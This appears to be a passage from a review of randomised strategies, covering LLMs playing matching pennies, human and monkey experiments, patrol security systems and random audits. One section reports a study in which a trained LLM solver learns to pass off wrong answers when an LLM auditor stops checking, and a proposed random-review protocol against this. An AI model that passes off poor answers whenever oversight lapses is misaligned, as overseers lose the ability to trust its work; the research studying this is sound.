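| Nemotron 3.5 | 93% | 52.8% | 30.6% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 56% | 73.7% | 8.5% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 78.1% | 0.3% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 2% | 99.0% | 9.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |

Gemma's problem was that it rarely used the random-number tool when the prize was larger. It drew a number in only 7% of those decisions, compared with 98% at k = 2, where the payoffs favour neither action. Qwen and Gemini also drew less often as the prize rose. Nemotron drew almost every time and still did worst, because as Column it played Left far too often, which a better random-number generator can't correct. At k = 8 and a base prize of $10, Row can earn about $31 a round by playing Top against a 30.6% chance of Left, instead of $18.75 in equilibrium.

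*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separates the decision to randomise from the ability to do so by making the random draws for the model. Two players each have seven horses, ranked from slowest to fastest, and race one unused horse against the other's in each of seven rounds. A player who picks at random from the remaining horses doesn't lose on average. Against a random order, each horse is equally likely to meet any of the opponent's horses, so no fixed order does better than any other. Yang confirmed numerically that reacting to earlier rounds doesn't help either. Before every round, the system gave each model a randomly chosen horse, which it could use or ignore.

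Five models from 2025 played ten tournaments against each other and against themselves, with three different prompts. One included the Chinese story of Tian Ji's horse race and encouraged clever play, one gave only the rules, and one stated that picking at random is the equilibrium. The weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, mostly ignored the random suggestion with all three prompts. The stronger ones, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tended to follow it when the prompt stated the equilibrium and the opponent was also strong.

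The stronger models stopped randomising against weak opponents and won more often. This is sensible, but it makes the stronger models predictable in turn. Ten tournaments per pair is a small sample, and Yang tested only one game. Still, both this experiment and Foster's found that models don't always use the random numbers they are given.

### What an opponent can learn from other copies

Foster estimated the opponent's gains by randomly splitting the replies to each prompt in half. The imaginary opponent chose the best action against one half and played it against the other. With the commercial models, the opponent learned from only five replies, but it still earned 16% to 26% more than the equilibrium payoff when the models had no tool.

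These gains depend on the prizes as well as on predictability. An opponent who perfectly predicts Row earns 33% more than in equilibrium. At k = 8, an opponent gains only about 7% against a Column player who always plays Right, but more than quadruples its payoff against one who always plays Left, because it wins the large prize every time. Gemini as Column never played Left at k = 4 or k = 8, so it lost little by being completely predictable. Nemotron without the tool usually chose the first action in the list, which let its opponent win the large prize whenever that action was Left.

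With the tool, Foster found a statistically clear gain against four of the six models, from about 4% for Qwen to 14% for Nemotron. The estimated gain against Luna was almost the same as against Qwen, so Luna is not clearly safer. Its margin of error includes zero because Foster had a quarter as many replies from Luna as from Qwen. Foster planned this analysis after reading the replies, and no opponent actually played against the models and adapted to them.

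The method works because a model behaves so similarly across separate conversations. When two copies of the same reasoning model played Row with the same prompt, they chose the same action at least 90% of the time in every case except Gemini at k = 4, where they agreed 57% of the time. In equilibrium they would agree half the time. A population of players with different fixed habits can be unpredictable to an opponent who hasn't met them, but copies of one model are too similar for that. A company that negotiates with one customer's agent can therefore learn how to play against every other customer who uses the same model.

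Such knowledge carries over better for some habits than for others. An opponent can exploit the preference for the first action only if it knows the order in which the model's prompt lists the actions, and a real opponent may not know this. The attraction to the large prize is more robust to changes in the prompt. At k = 8 and a base prize of $100, every reasoning model chose Top in at least 80% of replies to each of the twelve versions of the prompt. Foster leaves open whether the same biases appear in longer tasks or under very different instructions. The three commercial models are also not their developers' strongest, and more capable ones might select better strategies. However, the leading models of 2025 were no better at implementing a mix in Yang and Zhang's tests.

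### Other sources of randomness

When the equilibrium is known in advance, Foster suggests giving the model both the probabilities and the random-number tool. When it isn't, the program that runs the model could ask it for probabilities instead of an action and make the draw itself, so that randomising no longer depends on the model using the tool. This would probably help in simple games, since many of the replies Foster read contained the correct mix, but Foster did not test it.

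Models that can run code have a similar option. Yang and Zhang report that the web versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 produced the right frequencies when explicitly asked to generate the answer with code, though they don't include the data. They also warn that a model may not recognise when a more complicated task calls for a random choice.

Yang and Zhang tried two methods that need no code. In the first, they asked for many answers in one reply and kept only the last. Even the tenth answer was far from the requested probability, because the model was still compensating for the first nine. In the second, they picked one of the answers at random. With ten answers, the average frequency came fairly close to the target, but this method requires an outside source of randomness, which they could have used to make the original choice directly. Both methods also waste computation, especially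 when each answer is long.

A model could in principle extract randomness from its own token sampling by writing a string of heads and tails and basing its move on whether the number of heads is odd or even. If each symbol is heads with probability 70%, independently of the others, the number of heads in a string of just five symbols is odd with probability 50.5%. The method fails if the model balances heads and tails as it writes. Gemma's ten-choice sequences all contained exactly five of each letter, so the rule would have given the same move every time. A longer and less orderly string might avoid this, but the model would also have to count correctly and keep the string hidden from the opponent.

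If Yang and Zhang's explanation is right, training could address the cause more directly. A single reply can't show whether a model is following a 30% probability, so the reward would have to depend on a batch of replies to the same prompt. For adversarial games, the batch should also include sequences of moves, and the reward should penalise any pattern that lets a predictor guess the next move. Otherwise the model could earn the full reward by alternating between moves.

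## Experiments with people and monkeys in both games

People and monkeys also choose the wrong probabilities in these games and fall into patterns. Unlike the language models in Foster's experiments, many of them played for real rewards against an opponent who reacted to their moves, so researchers could measure whether these conditions make a player harder to predict.

### One larger prize

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, ran the original version of the game with unequal prizes. Their subjects were economics undergraduates, who earned about $35 on average in a two-hour session and had already played another two-person game ten times with changing partners, so they had some practice at strategic choices. In each version of matching pennies, 25 students played Row and 25 played Column, and each chose once. Winning paid 80 cents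 and losing paid 40 cents, except that Row's prize for Top and Left varied.

| Row's prize for Top and Left | Row played Top | Equilibrium | Column played Left | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 48% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| $3.20 | 96% | 50% | 16% | 12.5% |
| $0.44 | 8% | 50% | 80% | 90.9% |

With the $3.20 prize, 24 of the 25 Row players chose Top, much as the language models did later. Goeree and Holt conclude that the equilibrium prediction works in this game only by coincidence, when the payoffs are symmetric. Attitudes to risk can't explain the failure, because Row's equilibrium mix depends only on Column's payoffs. Column always gets either 40 or 80 cents, so even a very cautious Column player is indifferent only when Row plays 50/50.

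Row players had some reason to choose Top. Four Column players still chose Left, slightly more than in equilibrium, so Top earned 85 cents on average and Bottom only 74. But the Row players were so predictable that a Column player who always chose Right would have averaged 78 cents against them, compared with 60 in equilibrium.

Experience reduces this effect but does not remove it. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Jack Ochs with a similar asymmetry, in which Row players still chose Top much more than half the time after as many as 50 rounds. When Goeree, Holt and their colleagues repeated their own three games for ten rounds, the results were similar but less dramatic.

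A possible explanation is that people usually choose the better action but make mistakes, especially when mistakes are cheap. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, both players err in this way and each responds to the other's actual frequencies, mistakes included. In the most common version, Row plays Top with probability

1/(1 + e^(−λd)),

where d is how much more Top earns than Bottom on average, and λ measures how sharply the player responds to payoffs. Column follows the same rule. If λ is 5 per dollar, the $3.20 game should produce 82% Top and 22% Left, and the symmetric game 50% for both. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found that a model of this kind fits data from a variety of such games very well once it allows for risk aversion.

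### Averages and individual sequences

A single choice per person can't show whether anyone randomised. The 48% rate of Top choices in the symmetric game might come from 12 people who would always choose Top and 13 who never would.

In *Nonmetric test of the minimax theory of two-person zerosum games*, O'Neill (1987) had people play a zero-sum card game repeatedly. Each player has a joker and three number cards. One player wins if both show jokers or if they show different number cards, and the other wins otherwise. In equilibrium, both play the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20%. Each round has only two outcomes, so the prediction doesn't depend on how much people value money.

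The players' average frequencies and shares of wins were almost exactly as predicted, but individuals differed more than predicted. An opponent who learns an individual's habit can exploit it even when the group's average matches the prediction.

Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, re-examined O'Neill's data, looking at the order of the moves. They found strong serial correlation, meaning that a player's earlier choices helped to predict later ones. Several players also responded to their opponents' past moves, and Brown and Rosenthal take this as a sign that the players didn't believe their opponents were playing the equilibrium. Play didn't get closer to equilibrium with experience.

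These patterns could arise because people choose good probabilities but can't produce random sequences. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, tested this by having players of O'Neill's game specify a probability for each move. Their choices still didn't match the equilibrium, so poor randomising can't be the whole explanation.

### Serves and penalty kicks

Professional athletes have far more practice and more at stake. A tennis server chooses a direction and the receiver tries to anticipate it, as in matching pennies. Researchers can't observe the exact payoffs, but they can test whether a server wins equally often serving left and right, as indifference in equilibrium requires.

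*Nash at Wimbledon* applies this test to half a million serves. Men's win rates fit the theory closely. Women's, from about 150,000 of the serves, fit somewhat less well, but still far better than the choices of O'Neill's subjects. Equal win rates are not enough for equilibrium, though, because a server who alternated sides would also win equally often on both if the receiver never noticed.

Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, tested both parts of the minimax prediction on penalty kicks in professional football. Players' chances of success were statistically the same whichever side they chose, and their choices were serially independent. He reports that the tests had enough power to detect departures from equilibrium.

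It isn't clear how much of this is a general skill at being unpredictable. Penalty takers usually wait much longer between kicks than laboratory subjects do between rounds, and they often face a different goalkeeper, so they are less tempted to compensate for their last choice.

### Monkeys against three computer opponents

Dominic Barraclough, Michelle Conroy and Daeyeol Lee published an experiment in 2004 that varied how well the opponent could predict the player. *Neural mechanism for stochastic behaviour during a competitive game* (Soltani, Lee and Wang, 2006) describes the experiment and analyses its results further. Three rhesus monkeys played matching pennies against a computer by looking at one of two targets on a screen, and received a drop of juice if the computer had chosen the same target.

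The computer used three methods in turn:

- Algorithm 0 chose each target at random with probability one half, whatever the monkey did.
- Algorithm 1 looked for patterns in the monkey's earlier choices that day. It calculated how often the monkey chose each target overall and after each sequence of up to four choices, and tested whether any of these frequencies differed significantly from 50%.
- Algorithm 2 did the same, but also looked for patterns that depended on whether the monkey had been winning or losing.

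If the computer found no pattern, it chose each target with probability 1/2. Otherwise it used the strongest pattern to predict the monkey's next choice. If it predicted that the monkey would choose the right-hand target with probability p, it chose that target with probability 1 − p.

The table gives the percentages for monkeys C, E and F, in that order.

| Computer opponent | Chose the right-hand target | Copied the computer's last choice | Won juice |
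|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 0 | 70, 90, 33 | 67, 51, 57 | 50, 50, 49 |
| Algorithm 1 | 49, 51, 49 | 65, 73, 63 | 49, 49, 50 |
| Algorithm 2 | 49, 49, 47 | 55, 53, 57 | 48, 47, 48 |

All three monkeys favoured one target against algorithm 0, and monkey E eventually chose only that target. This did not reduce their rewards, because algorithm 0 chose at random. The preferences almost disappeared once algorithm 1 began to exploit them.

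But the monkeys also tended to repeat a choice that had just won and switch after a loss, which in this game always means copying the computer's last choice. Algorithm 1 ignored wins and losses, so it didn't exploit this habit, which grew stronger during that stage. An opponent who expected the habit would have predicted the monkeys' choices correctly in 63% to 73% of rounds. When algorithm 2 began to exploit it, the figure fell to between 53% and 57%.

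Harré (2018), in *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, confirmed the trend with a different measure, the amount of information the previous round gave about the monkey's next choice. He analysed about 156,000 rounds against algorithm 1, where this amount rose, and 113,000 against algorithm 2, where it fell. For one monkey it came close to one bit by the end of the algorithm 1 stage, so the last round almost completely determined the next choice. Harré doubts that the monkeys were following a rule about wins and losses, because the data can't distinguish that from simple copying, but an opponent can exploit the habit either way.

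All three monkeys played against the algorithms in the same order, so practice might explain part of the change. But practice doesn't explain well why a habit grew against one algorithm and shrank against the next.

The monkeys were more predictable than the juice column suggests, because the computer exploited them only weakly. If a monkey chooses the right-hand target 60% of the time, the computer chooses it 40% of the time, and the monkey still wins 48% of rounds. A computer that always chose the left-hand target would have cut this to 40%.

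Why did the monkeys develop such strong preferences against a random opponent? Soltani and colleagues explain them with a simple learning model. Let U be how much more the monkey values the right-hand target than the left, so that it looks right with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−U)). After each round, U shrinks by a factor α through forgetting, and the value of the chosen target changes by one amount after a win and another after a loss. If these two amounts add up to Δ, the average change against a random opponent is

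new U = αU + (P − ½)Δ.

Near 50/50, P − ½ is about U/4, so each round multiplies U by α + Δ/4. If this factor exceeds one, any small preference grows. The values fitted to each monkey's choices all met this condition, although two of them only narrowly. The monkeys were therefore unlikely to stay at 50/50 without an opponent that punished them for leaving it.

People don't always behave this way. *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022) found that people playing rock-paper-scissors played almost randomly against opponents they couldn't exploit, and learned to exploit the ones they could. The Yale Daily News reports a later experiment by Lee's group in which monkeys won more by countering the strategy of a computer that was trying to exploit them.

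Researchers can't judge an artificial agent's habits by its winnings against a random opponent, since monkey E won as often as any equilibrium player while choosing the same target nearly every time. Training an agent against an opponent that looks for only some patterns can also leave other patterns in place or let them grow, as happened with algorithm 1.

The monkeys' adjustment is less certain to carry over, because it requires an agent that keeps trying other moves. The small language model in the shaping experiment didn't drop its losing pattern. A language model with fixed parameters can adapt only through its prompt, and Llama-3-70B didn't adapt even with a full record of its losses. The monkeys, by contrast, had tens of thousands of rounds to adjust.

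### Machines that predict people

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs built machines that played matching pennies against people. People's next moves tend to depend on recent results, and both machines used this to predict them. For example, if a player had switched sides after losing twice in a row, the machine could predict another switch the next time the player lost twice in a row.

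Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, report that Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds (53.3%), an average gain of 0.065 a round. With random guessing, the win rate over that many rounds would have a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, so luck is very unlikely to explain even this small edge.

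Tian and colleagues' own program is based on the assumption that people reason in levels. The human tries to match the program's move. A level-0 player expects the program to repeat its last move and copies that move, as the monkeys tended to do. A level-1 player expects the program to predict that they will repeat their last move, and so to play the opposite, so they switch. A level-2 player plays the opposite of the program's last move, and a level-3 player repeats their own. A level-4 player makes the same move as a level-0 player.

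After each round, the program uses Bayes' rule to update its estimates of the player's level and of how likely the player is to change level after a win or a loss. It then usually plays the best reply to its prediction. Even when it is certain of the level, it makes the other move about 5% of the time, which makes its method harder to detect.

Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against a computer that chose at random. The order was random, and the volunteers did not know that the opponents differed. The program beat 27 of them, while the random computer broke even on average.

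A program can beat 90% of people while guessing far fewer than 90% of their moves. If everyone were equally predictable, a program that guessed right about 56% of the time would win roughly nine out of ten games of this length. The 1950s machine's small edge and the 27 victories are therefore more similar results than they seem.

The result also doesn't show that people reason in levels. After a win or a loss, each of the four levels predicts either that the player will repeat the last move or that they will switch, so a simple record of how often the player does each might predict just as well. Tian and colleagues compared their program only with random play, not with a machine of the older kind.

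These people were much harder to predict than the language models that nearly always alternated, but the models had no opponent to give them a reason to be unpredictable. Soltani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people produce more random sequences when they play a competitive game.

### Inspection in the laboratory

In the inspection game, a player's equilibrium mix should respond to changes in the other player's payoffs. *Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex is Correlated with the Relative Subjective Desirability* (Dorris and Glimcher, 2004) tested this with people and monkeys. An employee chooses between a certain reward and a risky option that pays more unless the employer inspects. The experimenters kept the employee's payoffs the same and varied the employer's cost of inspection from 0.1 to 0.9. In equilibrium, the share of risky choices equals that cost, while the inspection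 rate stays at 50%.

Five people played as employees against human employers. Another eight people and two monkeys played against a computer that estimated from past choices how likely the employee was to make the risky choice. In all three groups, risky choices became more common as inspections became more expensive. The monkeys could learn about this cost only through its effect on how often the computer inspected.

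Behaviour changed less with the inspection cost than equilibrium predicts. People and monkeys took the risk too often when the cost was low, and the monkeys took it too rarely when the cost was high. Dorris and Glimcher suggest that curiosity explains some of the extra risk-taking, since an employee who takes the certain reward doesn't learn whether the employer inspected. A learning agent with the same limited feedback would have a similar reason to break the rule occasionally.

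Play also cycled, as in the proofs about learning agents. In one session, a period of frequent inspections made the employee more cautious, the computer then inspected less, and the employee went back to taking risks.

At a cost of 0.5, where equilibrium play is a fair coin toss, three of the eight people made choices that depended statistically significantly on their previous choice. So did the monkeys in six of 47 blocks of rounds. Dorris and Glimcher note that their computer opponent may have been poor at exploiting such patterns, and that a better one might have reduced them, as happened in the matching pennies experiment.

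This experiment didn't change the employee's payoffs, so it doesn't test the penalty paradox, the prediction that heavier penalties reduce inspections but not violations. Goeree and Holt's results give some reason to doubt that prediction, because their Row players reacted strongly to a change in their own payoffs that should not have affected how they played. A heavier penalty similarly changes a potential violator's own payoffs.

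With the payoffs used earlier and λ = 1 for both sides, the quantal response model predicts violations in 18.5% of rounds and inspections in 43.5% when the penalty is 8. Doubling the penalty lowers violations to 5% and inspections to 31%, but in the exact equilibrium violations stay at 25%. The more sharply both sides respond to payoffs, the closer the model comes to the paradoxical result that a higher penalty does not reduce violations. A laboratory test would have to change the penalty while keeping the inspector's payoffs fixed, and run long enough for inspectors to notice that they are catching fewer people.

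## Randomised inspection with trained agents and in use

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when laboratory experiments raised the penalty, inspectors checked less often, as the equilibrium predicts, but offenders responded more than it predicts. The paper's own study replaces the people with two language models that learn from rewards. A *solver* answers programming problems or declines to answer, and an *auditor* decides whether to challenge each answer.

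### The solver and the auditor

Suppose the solver gains g by passing off a poor answer and loses p if an audit exposes it. Here g represents any tendency towards plausible but wrong answers left by earlier training. The auditor gains c for exposing a poor answer, loses k for each audit, and loses a further f for challenging a sound answer. The table gives the solver's payoff first, relative to its payoff for an honest answer.

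| | Audit | Do not audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut corners** | g − p, c − k | g, 0 |
| **Answer honestly** | 0, −f − k | 0, 0 |

This is the inspection game with a fee for false alarms. The equilibrium audit rate is still g/p, and the solver cuts corners with probability (k + f)/(c + f). With the earlier numbers (c = 4 and k = 1), a false-alarm fee of 2 raises that probability from 25% to 50%. A heavier penalty p again lowers only the audit rate.

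Agarwal and colleagues point out that learning agents are not in general drawn to this equilibrium, so they judge training by its outcomes, not by how close the agents get to the equilibrium. They would prefer a different result, with an honest solver and an auditor that rarely has to act, and they try to hold the agents near it by changing the rewards during training.

Both players were copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The auditor saw the problem and the solver's code, and either abstained or wrote one test that the code should fail if it had a bug. In each of 80 iterations, the solver trained for 75 steps against a frozen auditor, then the auditor trained for 75 steps against the frozen solver. After each iteration, a controller chose the next set of rewards from eight candidates according to how well each had worked recently. It scored a correct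 answer at 1, an exposed error at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and a missed error at −1.

| Training | Wrong answers, as a share of all samples |
|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

Most of the improvement came from abstaining on hard problems. When Agarwal and colleagues made the trained solver answer every problem, it failed on 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems, so it had learned to decline problems it was more likely to get wrong. On a newer set of programming problems, it again gave fewer wrong answers than the solver trained with right-or-wrong rewards (57% against 84%), but it solved fewer problems.

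### Why the auditor stopped auditing

With the fixed default rewards, the auditor abstained 99.7% of the time by the 46th iteration. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the solver improved until audits were no longer worthwhile. That explanation doesn't fit the final figures very well. In the small model with the default rewards, auditing is worthwhile once just over half of the answers are wrong, and about 60% of all samples were still wrong answers at the end.

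The difficulty of writing a good test may explain more. The default rewards gave the auditor 1 for exposing an error, −1 for a false alarm, −0.15 for a test that missed an error and −2 for an invalid test. Abstaining earned 0.05 if the code was correct and zero otherwise. If 60% of the answers were wrong and a fifth of the auditor's tests were invalid, the valid tests would have to expose 89% of the wrong answers they checked, even with no false alarms, for testing to earn more than abstaining.

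An auditor in this position may also be unable to recover. The training method compares eight replies to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. When the auditor abstains 99.7% of the time, all eight replies are abstentions in about 98% of groups. These replies all earn the same reward, so there is nothing to reinforce. In the inspection game, auditing should return when errors are common, but only if the auditor still occasionally audits. The small model that lost matching pennies to a trained shaper probably stayed in its losing pattern for a similar reason.

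Without audits, the solver had no reason to abstain from a problem. The default rewards gave it 0.1 for either abstaining or making an unexposed error, so attempting the problem could only help. If the auditor had exposed half of the errors, the solver would have done better to abstain whenever its chance of being right was below 38%.

It is less clear that the changing rewards worked because the controller chose them well. The controller used each of the eight sets between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their values were almost equal. Averaged over the run, abstaining earned the solver about 0.17 and an unexposed error about 0.02. That difference alone could have taught the solver to abstain. Fixed rewards set at these averages, or a random rotation, would be useful controls. Agarwal and colleagues also trained each variant only once.

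They tested the solver from each of eight training stages against the auditor from each of those stages. Pairs from the same stage averaged 0.173 and all 64 pairs averaged 0.165, so the final result didn't depend on two agents that happened to suit each other. But every auditor came from the same run. A solver trained from scratch to deceive the final auditor would be a harder test.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest a protocol that continues some inspection even when the auditor flags nothing. A judge reviews every answer that the auditor flags and a random share of the rest. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are fixed, and neither agent sees it. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, cheating adds 0.2 to the solver's reward and a rejection subtracts 2. If the auditor never flags an answer, cheating lowers the solver's expected reward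 once the judge reviews more than 12.5% of answers. The protocol protects against an auditor that flags too little, but not against one that flags right answers more often than wrong ones.

### Trained patrols and fresh opponents

A rising reward curve can't show that an inspector has become hard to exploit, because its opponent is changing too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) therefore recommends computing a best response to the finished agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2018) did this for a ranger and a poacher. The poacher sets snares on a grid and the ranger removes them. Each sees the other's footprints only in the square they currently occupy themselves.

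Wang and colleagues started with PSRO, a method that keeps a list of strategies for each side. It computes the equilibrium mix of the strategies on the lists, trains a new neural network for each side to beat the opponent's mix, adds it to that side's list and repeats. Old strategies stay available, which keeps the players from simply cycling. The exact version of this procedure reaches an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game, but training each network takes so long that the team could complete only four rounds on the larger grids.

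They improved the method by starting from sensible hand-written strategies, training partly against opponents outside the current mix, and practising first against poachers that all enter at the same point. The table gives the ranger's average payoff against the poacher's best response.

| Ranger's method | 3 × 3 grid | 5 × 5 grid | 7 × 7 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written sweep | −0.04 | −1.91 | −4.06 |
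| Basic PSRO | 0.65 | −8.98 | −10.65 |
| Improved method | 0.85 | −0.42 | −0.54 |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | 1.01 | Too large to run | Too large to run |

On the larger grids, a newly trained poacher exploited the ranger from basic PSRO more heavily than the simple sweep. Training was still far from settling. The poacher's response is exact only on the smallest grid. On the others it is another neural network, trained for longer than those on the lists, so a better poacher might beat the improved ranger by more than these figures show.

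A policy-gradient method did not converge. Wang and colleagues explain that it learned an average of all the possible sweeping routes. A ranger who randomises separately at every step may wander without completing any route. The ranger can be unpredictable and still cover the ground by drawing a whole route at random at the start.

In *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025) found the same problem from the attacker's side. They trained a neural network to watch patrolling robots and choose when and where to break in. An attack succeeded if no robot visited the chosen place for a set time. The network was untrained at the start of each trial and had between five minutes and an hour to watch and attack. The patrols followed fixed methods.

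| Patrol method | Attack at a random time and place | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Random next stop | 60% | 74% |
| Robots bid for places to visit (DTAP) | 42% | 64% |

The random patrol was the easiest of four methods to beat. Nobody could predict where its robots would turn next, but an attacker could see that they were all far away and that a place had not been visited for a long time. Learning added 22 percentage points to the attacker's success against DTAP and 14 against the random patrol, so DTAP was the more predictable patrol by the difference between the two columns. DTAP was still safer because it left fewer gaps.

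The trained attacker also did better than random attacks in a test on recordings of three real robots patrolling an office at random. For 90-second attacks with 20 minutes available, it succeeded in 84% of trials, compared with 72% for random attacks. There were only 25 recordings, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

Real poachers also differ from trained ones. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) train a patrol planner against a range of possible poacher behaviours, to limit how far it falls short of the best plan for whichever behaviour turns out to be real, and evaluate it on real poaching data. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) describes a theoretical counterpart for smuggling, in which a customs speedboat tries to detect a motorboat carrying contraband through a strait.

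### ARMOR and its successors

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR in August 2007. This software randomises the schedule of checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols at the terminals. It computes the best mix to commit to, as in inspector leadership. James Pita and colleagues described the system in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008).

For example, suppose one patrol can guard either terminal A or terminal B. An attacker gains 2 from an unguarded A or 1 from an unguarded B, and loses 1 at a guarded terminal. If the patrol guards A with probability a, attacking A earns 2 − 3a on average and attacking B earns 2a − 1. These are equal at a = 0.6, where either attack earns 0.2. If the patrol guarded each terminal half the time, the attacker could earn an average of 0.5 by attacking A.

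ARMOR solves a larger version with several possible types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and an estimated probability. It then draws each schedule at random from the resulting mix. In the example, an attacker who watches for months can learn the 60% but can't predict tomorrow's draw. *Patrol Security Game* (2024) mentions the US Federal Air Marshals among later users of such models.

Computer tests can compare these schedules with uniform random ones, but they use the payoffs that the designers assumed. The absence of attacks adds very little evidence that the schedules work. If an airport could expect one attack in 50 years, the chance of five years without an attack would be 90% without any new system and 95% with a system that halved the risk.

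The US Coast Guard's PROTECT system, which plans patrols in Boston harbour, had a somewhat better evaluation. Its developers compared its schedules with earlier ones made by people, which had a visible weekly pattern, and a team of mock attackers assessed the patrols. Mock attackers can notice a pattern, but they don't have a real attacker's aims or face the same risks.

### Field evidence on random audits

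Inspectors can see the violations they catch but not the ones they deter. If the same number of inspections finds half as many violations as the year before, people may be complying more or predicting the inspections better. A control group and a separate measure of compliance can help distinguish these explanations, but security agencies can rarely leave some sites unprotected for comparison.

Lin and colleagues predict that as requests to delete personal data increase, an auditor may do better to inspect AI companies less, because poor deletion becomes easier to detect. They note that this agrees with recent reductions in audits in China. But a budget cut would also reduce audits, so without a control group the agreement is weak evidence for their model.

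*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011) reports an experiment that Henrik Kleven and colleagues ran with the Danish tax authorities on a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authorities thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year they sent letters to a random selection from both groups, telling some taxpayers that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

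The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks had already reported, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves. Past audits and the letters both raised self-reported income and had no effect on the rest. This is good evidence that people respond to an announced audit rate, but it doesn't test unpredictability, because no taxpayer had a pattern of draws to learn.

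When polluters don't try to predict inspections, choosing the right factories to inspect can matter more than surprising them. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo and colleagues report an experiment in which an Indian environmental regulator doubled its inspections of some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more than the others. The regulator reserved heavy penalties for extreme polluters, and inspectors seldom found them on random visits. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator's own staff reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

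### How a random inspector becomes predictable

Staff may override a draw that doesn't look random to them. If the airport patrol in the example refused to visit the same terminal two days running, it would alternate between terminals. ARMOR's designers expected such interference. They let officers change the schedule for local reasons and added a warning for when the changes make it less random. The Coast Guard's weekly pattern shows that people fall into predictable habits when they plan patrols by hand.

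Limited capacity leaves gaps that an attacker can see. In Ward and colleagues' simulations, the trained attacker succeeded in 91% of trials against one robot and still in 44% against twelve. Extending this to human inspectors is an inference, but someone who knows that the only inspection team is in another city doesn't need to predict its next random draw.

A faulty random number generator can make draws predictable without anyone noticing. Eddie Tipton, the head of information security at the US Multi-State Lottery Association, secretly programmed its generator so that he could predict the winning numbers on certain dates. He pleaded guilty in 2017. An inspection schedule could fail in the same way, or because its software restarts from the same seed, though this is again an inference.

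Someone who has a leaked inspection plan does not need to predict the inspector's choices. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges by US regulators over its use of leaked inspection plans, among other misconduct. Former employees of the body that inspects auditors had helped the firm learn which of its audits the inspectors would examine, and KPMG staff revised the files beforehand. The inspectors chose many of these audits by risk and not at random, but a leaked random selection would have been just as useful to KPMG.

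Inspectors of finished work can reduce this risk by making the draw only after the work is final, as in Agarwal and colleagues' protocol. A tax office can wait until people have filed their returns, but a patrol has to choose its route before the attacker acts.
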